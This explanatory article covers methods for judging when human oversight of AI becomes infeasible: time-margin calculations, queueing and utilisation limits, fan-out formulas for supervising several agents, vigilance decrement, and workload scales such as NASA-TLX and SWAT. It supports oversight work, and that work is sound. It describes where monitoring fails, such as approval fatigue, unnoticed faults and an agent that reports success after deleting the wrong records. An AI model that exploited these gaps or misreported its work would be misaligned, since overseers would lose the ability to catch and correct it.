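# How to Find Out When Human Oversight of AI Becomes Infeasible: Workload Studies, Cognitive Task Analysis and Incident Investigation

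## What it means for human oversight to be infeasible

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the job of monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to prevent harm. The person with that job, the overseer, may be a safety driver in a self-driving car, a radiologist who checks the findings of a scan-reading program, or a programmer who approves the commands of an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one). Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Oversight is infeasible when even a competent, motivated overseer could not do the job to the required standard under the actual conditions.

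Training or closer supervision may fix oversight that someone does badly, but neither helps when no one can do the job. Keeping a person in the post can then make matters worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that such a post creates an illusion of control, and that the overseer can become a scapegoat for designers' or managers' failures.

### Monitoring and intervening

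Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the role and trained them for it. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour and outputs with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, legal standard or professional norm. Intervening means acting on the results by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or having the system redesigned. In one of their examples, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who spots a false alarm overrides it, and the clinical lead can suspend the tool if the errors form a pattern.

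To monitor an AI system, the overseer has to receive signs of trouble, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an effective action has to be available at that moment. If any of these conditions is missing, oversight fails. For example, a radiologist with perfect information cannot correct a tool's errors without permission to override it.

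The difficulty of human oversight depends on what the organisation wants it to achieve. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition: taking over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, detecting its errors, and achieving better joint performance than human or machine alone. A safety driver might be able to take the wheel when the car alerts them but unable to catch errors that trigger no alert. The difficulty also depends on the period over which outputs are reviewed. Someone who cannot check each output as it appears may still find a pattern in several weeks of records. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and they treat this slower review as a layer of oversight in its own right.

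Writers use the word "oversight" differently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) mostly call real-time intervention "control" and reserve "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact.

### What an overseer needs

Two years before that framework, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, had asked what must be true of the overseer. They arrived at four requirements, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

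- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does, or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work takes this away.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to see the risk and to pick an action that would reduce it. This fails when a warning leaves only a few seconds to work out what is wrong.
- Self-control: the overseer can settle on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping attention on the task. It fails when watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
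- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour does not.

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires. Any claim that oversight is infeasible must therefore state a standard, which usually covers whether people can do the task reliably as well as whether they can do it at all. A person may be able to perform a difficult rescue but succeed only once in ten attempts. Kolaczkowski (2007), in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a report for the US nuclear regulator on how plant staff respond to fire, lists feasibility and reliability as separate things to demonstrate.

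The fourth requirement differs from the other three because replacing the overseer can fix a failure to meet it. Replacing the racist overseer solves the problem, but if the stop button doesn't work, a new overseer is as helpless as the old one.

### The replacement test

Accident specialists had already turned that thought into a test. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, credits it to Johnston, a human factors specialist and airline training captain, who proposed it in 1995 as the "substitution test". The investigator imagines replacing the person involved with someone from the same work area who has comparable qualifications and experience, then judges whether the substitute would probably have behaved differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If not, Johnston argued, blaming the individual only hides what is wrong with the system. A version of the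 test is still in official use at the start of NHS England's *Being fair tool*, which hospitals use when a safety incident raises concerns about a staff member's conduct.

Reason discusses an example from Marx, a safety consultant, in which a technician has to inspect an aircraft's fuselage for cracks at night. In one of Marx's versions, the technician skips the required work stand and bright lights, walks underneath with a flashlight, and misses a crack. The inspection was feasible, since a conscientious replacement would have done better by fetching the stand. In a further version that Reason considers, the stand is broken, there are no strong lights, the shift is short of people and the aircraft is about to leave. The technician again uses the flashlight and misses the crack. This time the inspection was infeasible, because even a conscientious replacement could have refused to do it but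 could not have done it properly.

Johnston designed his test to judge whether someone was to blame, and it needs two changes before investigators can use it to judge whether a task was feasible. First, the imagined replacement has to be competent and motivated, not merely similar to the person involved. Johnston asked what typical peers would have done, but if a whole workforce has been poorly trained or has drifted into skipping checks, every peer would have failed where a properly trained person might have succeeded. Second, the replacement has to have worked the same uneventful shifts. Someone who steps in a minute before an accident will be more alert than almost anyone is after months of those shifts, so a comparison with that person makes the job look more feasible than it is.

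Oversight may still be feasible even when many people fail at it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, even though their success in finding defects varied a good deal. This is a reason to suspect infeasibility, but someone could have produced the evidence, and an overseer with better guidance about which test to run might have found the defect.

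### How oversight becomes infeasible

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a human reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to intervene and a way to change the result. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. Psychologists would add the ability to sustain attention, which authority does not provide. Oversight becomes infeasible mainly when one of these needs is not met.

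Human oversight is most obviously infeasible when there is too little time to intervene. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's automatic fuel injection control, which runs too fast for any human to supervise. In slower systems, feasibility depends on whether the time margin (the time available for an intervention minus the time the overseer needs for it) is positive. Overseers need much of that time to build situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which an overseer responding to an alarm cannot do. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge argued that the response has to be automatic, and that the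 plant should not be built if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Sometimes oversight is infeasible because there are too many items to check, even though each would be easy. An overseer who receives 480 requests in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, with no breaks. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. When it exceeds some limit, performance drops below an acceptable standard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents produce more than people can review, and notes that it can set in long before any visible failure. Agents add to the workload because their intermediate steps need checking as well as their results. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list the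 reasoning traces, plans, tool choices and messages between components that an overseer would have to follow, all of them long and quickly produced. Users who receive many similar permission requests develop approval fatigue, paying less attention to each new request they approve.

In other jobs, the overseer has enough time but lacks the information or expertise to judge. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, because the plan does not contain that detail. Manheim and Homewood argue that automated tests or formal proofs can verify AI-written changes to complex software, but that watching the changes in real time is not meaningful, because often even the software's developers do not understand what a change will affect. Overseers who cannot judge tend to accept the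 machine's answer. Psychologists call this automation bias, which a standard definition quoted by Sterz and colleagues describes as using an automated aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Human oversight can also fail when people must watch for a long time with few events. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for brief, occasional signals missed more of them as the watch went on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews decades of research on this decline and reproduces curves from three laboratories, each with about thirty signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to a little over 50% within two hours. Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could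 reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The last finding matters for the replacement test because it suggests that a more motivated person would do no better on the same watch. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Observers may become less able to tell signals from background, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop looking for stretches at a time.

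The early vigilance studies support a weaker conclusion than the one Bainbridge drew from them, that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" beyond about half an hour. Someone who catches half the signals might still be useful as one safeguard among several, but would be unacceptable as the last line of defence.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. It can look like the same problem, but it comes from experience with the system rather than time on watch. Sterz and colleagues observe that turning to other tasks is rational when a system works reliably, and that a long run without bad consequences can teach carelessness. A replacement with the same months of trouble-free experience would probably have learned the same habit. Whether such a job counts as infeasible depends on whether the organisation could have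 countered the habit, for instance with training that exposes overseers to real system errors.

Finally, the overseer may see the problem in time but have no power to stop it. The stop button may not work, or the organisation may routinely ignore what the overseer does. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human only as a formality and give that person no way to disagree. AI agents add a technical problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the traditional tools, emergency kill-switches and rollbacks, might not work on them, and a rollback is impossible when an action cannot be reversed.

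### Bainbridge's argument

Several of these conditions tend to occur together, and Bainbridge's paper remains the best-known explanation of why. The paper is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In Bainbridge's account, the designer thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

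People do poorly at the job automation leaves them, which is to monitor the plant and take over when something goes wrong. They are bad at watching for rare events. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without practice, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now handle the plant like a beginner. Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge that people gain and keep only by using it. Rusty skills matter most at takeover, because something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

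Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a computer does the job because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. A person cannot verify such decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted.

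Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument and reports no experiment. She did not think the situation hopeless, and suggested alarms, simulator practice, a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and automatic shutdown where shutting down is cheap. Her point about the difficulty of checking automated decisions is weaker where an independent check is easier than the original decision, such as when a program verifies a mathematical proof. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch the errors of automated systems. Her argument that operators lose skill has held up better. Mitchell and colleagues now extend it to AI agents, arguing that people who delegate work to agents get less practice in the critical thinking needed to oversee them. Their paper is a position paper, and they describe the evidence for agents in particular as still emerging.

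### Three ways of finding out

Researchers use three kinds of method to find out whether a particular job is infeasible. In workload studies, they test whether one person has enough time and mental capacity to do the job. In cognitive task analysis, they use interviews and observation to learn what an overseer must notice, know and decide, and whether the necessary cues and expertise are there. After oversight has failed, investigators ask whether the person on duty, or any competent replacement, could have prevented the harm. Nuclear regulators combine these approaches. Higgins, Fleger and Pieringer wrote a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff use it to review applications for plant licences. It covers task analysis, staffing and the review of operating experience.

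## Calculating whether the overseer has enough time

An analyst can sometimes show that oversight is infeasible before anyone attempts it, by comparing the time the job takes with the time available. If the job takes too long even on generous assumptions, no overseer could do it. The calculation differs for a single emergency, a stream of requests, and a group of machines that one person supervises.

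### The time margin in an emergency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a detailed method for emergencies. During a fire, some nuclear plants rely on staff to leave the control room and work valves and circuit breakers by hand, so that the reactor shuts down safely. Kolaczkowski sets out how to judge whether they would have time. The time available runs from the first cue to the moment when harm occurs if nobody acts. It has to cover four steps:

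- Detecting: an alarm, an instrument or a passing operator gives the first sign of fire. The clock starts here, at T0.
- Diagnosing: the crew confirms the fire, locates it and works out what needs doing.
- Deciding: the crew commits to an action. Kolaczkowski counts this as part of diagnosis, which ends at T1.
- Acting: staff collect procedures, tools and protective gear, travel to the equipment, operate it and check that it responded. This ends at T2.

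Harm occurs at T3, so the time margin is T3 − T2. Engineers calculate T3 from how the fire and reactor would behave, and get T2 by timing a crew in a rehearsal. Kolaczkowski advises plants to pick the crew at random, not from those fresh out of training, and to leave tools in their usual places. If the crew cannot finish in time, the action is infeasible as planned. The plant can then shorten the route, store equipment closer or assign more people, and try again. Otherwise it has to protect the reactor by other means, such as fire barriers.

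A positive margin in rehearsal shows that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable. Kolaczkowski uses "reliable" to mean that different crews can repeat the action dependably under varying conditions. A real fire may spread faster than the engineers assumed, which makes T3 earlier. T2 may come later because of smoke, water on the floor, a locked door or a stiff valve wheel, or because people differ in strength, memory or response to stress. Analysts can allow for these uncertainties by making pessimistic estimates from the start, or by adding time for each possible delay.

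In 2004, when the Commission was considering a new rule, six experts estimated how much time to add to rehearsal times to allow for the conditions of a real fire. In one of their hypothetical cases, a crew took 24 minutes in rehearsal to protect a plant's cooling water system. The experts' totals for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. Much of the disagreement came from one step, closing a valve by hand, which took 4 minutes in rehearsal and between 5 and 14 minutes in their estimates. If harm occurred after 32 minutes, the margin based on the rehearsal would be 8 minutes, but four of the six experts' totals would exceed the time available.

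The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the rehearsed time, here 48 minutes. The factor of two is expert judgement. The organisers looked for data to base a margin on and found none that fitted. The Commission later dropped the rule, and Kolaczkowski cautions against treating the factor as a requirement. The times used in the calculation can also be uncertain. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) gathered them for a Korean study of fire risk by interviewing operators, and Kolaczkowski warns that operators can be optimistic about how fast they would act.

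The same calculation works for an AI agent. Suppose an agent that pays invoices holds each transfer for 120 seconds so that an overseer can cancel it. The overseer needs 15 seconds to notice the alert, 50 to compare the account number with the invoice, 10 to decide, and 15 to cancel the payment and confirm that it stopped. This takes 90 seconds in total, leaving a margin of 30. Cancelling is feasible, but an organisation that wanted twice the rehearsed time would have to hold transfers for 180 seconds. When the time available is short and the task complex, Kolaczkowski doubts that a pass-or-fail calculation can determine feasibility, because the uncertainties may be larger than the margin. "Short" here means tens of minutes at most, and much oversight of AI agents has to happen faster.

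### Requests that queue

The payment example assumes that the overseer is free when the alert comes. An overseer who handles many requests may still be busy with an earlier one. How often that happens depends on utilisation, the fraction of working time in which the overseer is busy with oversight tasks:

utilisation = requests per hour × hours per request

If 40 requests arrive each hour and each takes 2 minutes to review, the overseer gets 80 minutes of work every hour. The overseer can finish only 30 of those requests, so the backlog grows by 10 an hour and reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour day. Setting priorities better doesn't prevent this. Someone has to shorten the reviews, leave some requests unreviewed or hire a second overseer.

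At 25 requests an hour, the work takes 50 minutes and utilisation is 83%. The work now fits into the hour, but requests can still queue, because they arrive at random and sometimes cluster, and the overseer cannot use quiet minutes to review requests that have not arrived. The simplest model of this assumes one overseer who takes requests in order, independent arrivals, and review times that vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution). When a new request arrives, there are on average u / (1 − u) requests ahead of it, including the one under review, where u is utilisation. At 83% utilisation, that is five requests. Each takes two minutes on average, so the new request waits an average of ten minutes before its review begins.

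The table applies this model to an overseer whose reviews take two minutes on average.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review | Reviews not finished within 10 minutes of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 1.3 minutes | 5% |
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 8% |
| 21 | 70% | 4.7 minutes | 22% |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes | 43% |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 61% |
| 40 | over 100% | grows without limit | approaches 100% |

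Whether a wait is dangerous depends on what the agent does in the meantime. An agent that stops until someone approves its request loses time but does no harm. If the agent carries on unless someone stops it, every minute in the queue leaves less time to prevent harm. Suppose harm follows ten minutes after the request. An overseer who receives 25 requests an hour and takes an average of two minutes to review each one would finish 43% of the reviews too late. To bring the late share down to 5%, the organisation would have to cut the flow to 12 requests an hour. The overseer would then be free for more than half the time, and an employer who saw only the utilisation figure might well give that person more work.

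The average wait depends on the spread of review times as well as their average. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average wait at 25 requests an hour would be five minutes instead of ten. If most reviews were short and a few were very long, with a standard deviation twice the average, the wait would be 25 minutes. AI agents plausibly produce the last pattern, since approving a file search takes seconds, while checking a large change to a program may take an hour.

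### The 70% limit

Engineers often treat 70% utilisation as the most an operator can sustain. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) states that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. It cites a 1978 paper by Schmidt on air traffic controllers, a 1983 book by Rouse, and an experiment that Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007.

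Lee, Kolling and Lewis summarise two of these studies in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*. Schmidt modelled the controller as a queue and found that the average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain had people redirect cruise missiles in a simulation and found that their performance dropped significantly above 70% utilisation. Lee and colleagues call the finding robust and mention a later study of unmanned aircraft that found the same effect.

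Schmidt's result is about delay, which rises smoothly with utilisation and doesn't jump at 70%. In the simple model above, the average wait is 1.9 times the average review time at 65% utilisation, 2.3 times at 70% and 3 times at 75%. The highest acceptable utilisation depends on how long a request can safely wait. The missile experiment is better evidence that people themselves perform worse at high utilisation, but it covers only one task.

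Lee and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which showed no threshold. Twenty-eight people with no experience of air traffic control set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. They alternated between stretches of continuous work and short breaks, and the researchers calculated utilisation from the start of each break. The chance of an error rose roughly linearly, from about 28% at the lowest utilisation (33%) to about 36% at the highest (90%). Utilisation always climbed as a stretch of work went on, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being busy from that of time since the last break, but participants made many errors even at utilisations well below 70%.

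EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, also uses the 70% figure, but for a different reason. It treats a sector of airspace as full when the tasks in its simulation take up 70% of a controller's time, or 42 minutes an hour. The other 18 minutes are for recovery and for work that the simulation cannot represent as separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. EUROCONTROL's analysts set the threshold by adjusting their model alongside real-time simulations, so it is specific to that model and its list of tasks. Other authorities may use different thresholds. In the questions from a June 2025 workshop held by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO (2025), an anonymous participant wrote that Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60% and the US Federal Aviation Administration uses 90%.

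For oversight of AI, 70% utilisation is a reasonable warning level, though it is not a measured limit of human capacity. If an overseer has to follow agents' activity as well as answer their requests, a figure based on the requests alone will be far too low. Utilisation also counts a minute of routine clicking the same as a minute of hard diagnosis, a difference that mental workload scales are meant to capture.

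### How many agents one person can supervise

Military planners wanted to know how many unmanned vehicles one person could supervise at once, a number called the fan-out. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, trace the usual formula to work on robots by Olsen, Goodrich and Wood. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Each robot goes through a cycle of neglect and interaction, and it occupies the person only during the interaction. The rest of the cycle is free for other robots, so the number that fit is

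fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If AI agents can run unattended for 10 minutes and each check takes 2, the cycle lasts 12 minutes and one person can supervise 6 agents. Those agents need 30 checks an hour, which take all 60 minutes, so the formula puts the overseer at 100% utilisation. That can work only if each check comes due just as the previous one ends. According to Nehme and Cummings, this requires that no vehicle ever waits in a queue, that the operator never idles while a vehicle needs help, and that the operator always attends to the right one. They conclude that these assumptions cannot hold.

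Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time has two parts. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs attention. Interaction time includes reorientation, the time an operator takes to recall what a vehicle was doing. Interruptions can make reorientation longer. Froehle and White, who studied a hospital radiology department, describe how an interrupted worker forgets details of a job and needs extra time to regain the same level of knowledge.

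Time spent waiting or reorienting is added to the checking time in the formula. If it adds 3 minutes to each 2-minute check, the fan-out falls from 6 agents to 10 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 3. To bring the fan-out back to 6, the agents would have to be autonomous enough to run unattended for 25 minutes instead of 10.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. Most participants had military or flying experience, though none had operated unmanned aircraft in service. Each participant used one of four levels of automation, with three people at each level, and completed two sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The average interaction took 82 seconds, and the average wait in a queue was 35 seconds. When the operator failed to notice that an aircraft needed attention, the delay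 averaged 264 seconds. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, while others let an aircraft fly into a threat area.

Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The drop was smallest at the highest level, management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Many AI agents also act unless someone objects. This removes most of the routine interactions, but the operator still has to notice when something is wrong.

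More help from the computer did not always shorten the waits. At the second-highest level, the software warned of upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. In the busier session, they were not effectively controlling even their four aircraft.

With only three people at each level, the exact percentages are weak evidence, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The percentages are also reductions in a calculated number of aircraft. Every participant supervised four, so the experiment did not test whether people can manage the number that the formula gives. The researchers assumed that participants had lost awareness if they did nothing while an aircraft needed help, but some of them may have been thinking. The more credible finding is that unnoticed problems caused far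 more waiting than queues did, accounting for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

The formula treats waiting time as fixed, but waits depend on how many agents the overseer has. The 3 minutes in the example might be right for someone with six agents and too long for someone with three, in which case the true limit is between three and six. The formula also counts time spent in the queue twice, because the overseer is working on one agent while another waits. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of the exact number.

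Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, dealt with the fixed waits. They used a discrete event simulation, a program that steps through a mission event by event and tracks which vehicles the operator is serving and which are waiting. In an experiment with 74 participants, they found that the busier people were, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in attention. Adding this relation to the simulation made it reproduce the data more accurately and predict better for other combinations of vehicles.

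Adding an agent raises utilisation, which lengthens the lapses and so leaves more agents waiting. An estimate of how many agents an overseer can handle will therefore be too high if it is based on waits measured under a light load. Average figures can also hide short periods of overload. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts the fan-out idea into a dynamic model for predicting an operator's workload.

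### What the calculations leave out

The queue and the fan-out formula both treat tasks as independent, but AI agents that share a model, a set of instructions or an online service may fail together. If six agents stop at the same moment and each needs two minutes of the overseer's time, the last one waits ten minutes for its check to begin, even if utilisation was low that day. An analyst can therefore calculate the wait for the worst plausible cluster as well as the average wait. Kolaczkowski treats linked actions similarly, placing two actions one after the other on the same timeline if an operator cannot start one until the other is finished.

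Agents that do different jobs complicate the calculation further. Nehme and Cummings note that switching between unlike tasks takes extra time, and that the operator has to choose which agent to serve first. Serving the most urgent request first shortens its wait but lengthens the wait for others, so an organisation needs to estimate the wait separately for each kind of request.

The time needed to review an AI agent's work is harder to establish than the time needed to shut a valve. The valve rehearsal ends when someone confirms that the valve is shut, but a review has no such visible end. If logs show that people approve requests after 20 seconds on average, an adequate review might still take five minutes. An analyst who puts 20 seconds into the formula will find that the overseer has plenty of time, but only because the overseer is not reviewing properly. It is safer to decide what a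 review must include, time competent people doing all of it, and use that figure.

The most serious assumption is that something alerts the overseer to every failure. Kolaczkowski starts timing when someone detects the fire, but the timeline shows that the fire grows undetected before that. A queue contains only the requests that agents make, so an agent that deletes the wrong records and reports success never appears in it. The overseer can find such a fault only by checking, and how soon depends on the time between checks. Someone who checks six agents in turn, spending two minutes on each, returns to the same agent every 12 minutes. If a fault starts at a random moment, the next check comes six minutes later on average. If the harm is complete within five minutes, the overseer will be too late more than half the time, even with perfect judgement.

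A failing result is more reliable than a passing one, because most of what the models omit, such as lapses, reorientation and silent faults, makes the job harder. If the work does not fit even with short reviews and no interruptions, the oversight is infeasible as organised, unless the analyst has underestimated the time available. Kolaczkowski notes that this can happen when engineers assume the worst about a fire. The organisation can also change the job to make oversight feasible. Two overseers could handle the 40 requests an hour at 67% utilisation, or an automatic filter might remove half of the requests.

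A passing result is much weaker evidence than a failing one. It means that the overseer could complete the steps in time if they notice the problem, understand it and choose the right action. Cummings and Mitchell point out that boredom and complacency can erode situation awareness when there is little to do, so a low utilisation figure does not guarantee that the overseer is paying attention. An overseer who approves every request after ten seconds would pass every calculation described here, because they have a short queue and an ample time margin, but would stop no faults.

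## Measuring mental workload and finding its limits

Utilisation doesn't measure how hard the work is, so researchers also measure mental workload. They ask people to rate it, score their performance on the job, give them a second task and score their performance on it, or record bodily signals such as heart rate. They can estimate a workload limit, which they call the "redline", by raising the demand until performance fails.

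### Rating scales

The best-known scale is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which two NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After finishing a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six subscales, and a higher score always means more workload. The table gives an imaginary overseer's ratings after an hour of reviewing an AI agent's requests.

| Scale | What the person rates | Rating |
|---|---|---|
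| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering and deciding the task took | 80 |
| Physical demand | How much bodily activity it took | 5 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | 75 |
| Performance | How far the person fell short of doing the task well (0 is perfect) | 40 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform at that level | 70 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the person felt | 60 |

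The ratings add up to 330 out of 600, an average of 55. The original procedure weighted the scales before combining them. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers now commonly use the plain total, because weighting takes time and its benefit is unclear. The plain total makes desk work look lighter than it feels because it includes physical demand. Without that scale, this overseer's average would be 65.

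The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT) comes from the US Air Force. In the manual, Reid, Potter and Bressler (1989), in *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)*, divide workload into three loads with three levels each:

- Time load runs from often having spare time (level 1) to almost never having any (level 3).
- Mental effort load runs from almost automatic activity to complex work that takes total attention.
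- Psychological stress load runs from little confusion, risk, frustration or anxiety to intense stress that takes great self-control.

After a task, the person gives three numbers, such as 2-2-2, which takes a few seconds. Combining them into one score requires knowing how much each load matters to that person, so before the experiment each participant sorts 27 cards, one for every combination of levels, from the lowest workload to the highest. A program checks whether the order fits a sum of three separate values, one for each load. For example, someone who ranks time level 2 above time level 1 on one pair of cards should do so on every pair that differs only in time. The program then finds the values that best reproduce the order, scaled so that 1-1-1 scores 0 and 3-3-3 scores 100.

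Suppose that for one overseer the middle levels are worth 15 points for time, 10 for effort and 12 for stress. A rating of 2-2-2 then scores 37. For a colleague who minds interruptions more, the middle levels might be worth 30 for time and 10 each for effort and stress, so the same rating scores 50.

People rate their own mental workload consistently. Schvaneveldt, Gomez and Reid, in *Modeling Mental Workload*, cite reliability coefficients of 0.90 or higher for repeated ratings. But people can only rate the workload they are aware of, and they usually do so from memory after the task is over.

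### Performance and bodily signals

Performance on the job itself is the most direct measure, since it is what the organisation cares about. Researchers record how long each item takes and how many errors people make. But Kuo and colleagues point out that people can keep their error rate low by trying harder. Two overseers may then perform equally well even though one has plenty of capacity left and the other has none, and the difference shows only when the work gets harder.

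A second task is meant to reveal that spare capacity. The overseer might have to press a key whenever a tone sounds, and slower responses would suggest that the main job leaves less capacity free. But responding to the tones adds to the workload. Schvaneveldt and colleagues raise another problem, which is that researchers cannot make sure people put the main task first. An overseer who concentrates on the tones will appear to have spare capacity while their reviews get worse. Researchers can avoid adding work by timing a task that is already part of the job, such as answering routine messages.

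Bodily signals give a continuous record of workload without interrupting anyone. Sensors on the body pick up heart rate, an eye-tracker measures pupil size, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Researchers often combine these signals with ratings. *Real-Time Neurophysiological and Subjective Indices of Cognitive Engagement in High-Speed Flight* combined wireless EEG and heart rate with workload ratings from six experienced US Army helicopter pilots flying demanding simulated missions. It is hard to tell whether workload caused a change in a signal, because pupils also widen in dim light and the heart also speeds up with movement or fear. According to Kuo and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on which signals are most reliable.

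### Raising demand until performance fails

To estimate a workload limit, researchers first decide what counts as failure, because choosing the criterion after seeing the results would let them put the limit almost anywhere. They then raise the demand in steps, measure workload and performance at each step, and note the workload at which performance first fails.

The best-known limit is a SWAT score of 40, give or take 10. Reid and Colle proposed it in 1988 after reviewing earlier studies, most of which used sets of laboratory tasks. Researchers later tested it with an air-to-ground combat task and an objective criterion for performance, and their estimate fell within the same range. That is encouraging because the combat task is very unlike the laboratory tasks. But the range from 30 to 50 covers a fifth of the scale. The two overseers who rated their work 2-2-2 scored 37 and 50, both within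 that range, so we cannot use the limit to tell whether either is overloaded. Schvaneveldt and colleagues also describe 40 as the level at which workload begins to affect performance, which may come well before performance becomes unacceptable.

Schvaneveldt and colleagues used the limit in their own experiment. On ten days, eight people worked through 22 combinations of three tasks: following a moving target with a joystick, pressing keys to show where a mark had appeared, and counting high-pitched tones. They gave SWAT ratings after each block of trials. The ratings reached the limit of 40 in 1% of blocks in the easiest condition and in 81% of blocks with all three tasks at their hardest. The same blocks were over the limit whether the ratings were scored with each person's own scale or with one scale for the group.

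The researchers then trained neural networks to predict whether a block would be rated over the limit, based on the tasks and the person's performance. The networks were right 85–95% of the time on their training data, but only 70–75% on new data. Schvaneveldt and colleagues thought a practical warning system would need 90–95%. Networks trained on one person's data did better on average, and for two of the eight people they were accurate enough. Even a perfect network would only have predicted ratings. The researchers took the limit of 40 from earlier work and did not test whether performance became unacceptable there.

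A series of experiments with a NASA flight-task simulator came closer to testing for failure. In *Detection of Operator Performance Breakdown as an Automation Triggering Mechanism*, Yoo, Lee and Landry looked for the point at which people lose control of a task, so that automation could take over. They defined a breakdown as performance that stays below a minimum for longer than a set time. Fifteen people with no experience of the simulator did three tasks at once for 18 minutes. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of the screen, responded to warning lights and gauges within five seconds, and kept two fuel tanks at a set level. The joystick task became harder every two minutes, through nine levels, while the other two tasks stayed the same. Participants had to say when they felt they had broken down, and 12 of the 15 reported a breakdown.

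Yoo and colleagues then looked for a rule to detect the breakdown from the joystick task alone. They tried 25 combinations of how many pixels the target could stray and for how long. The table shows average results for five of them.

| Distance from the centre | Minimum duration | Breakdown time detected | Normal time wrongly flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 5 seconds | 99% | 90% | 0 seconds |
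| 10 pixels | 10 seconds | 89% | 56% | 8 seconds |
| 15 pixels | 10 seconds | 73% | 27% | 15 seconds |
| 20 pixels | 15 seconds | 51% | 10% | 172 seconds |
| 25 pixels | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% | 141 seconds |

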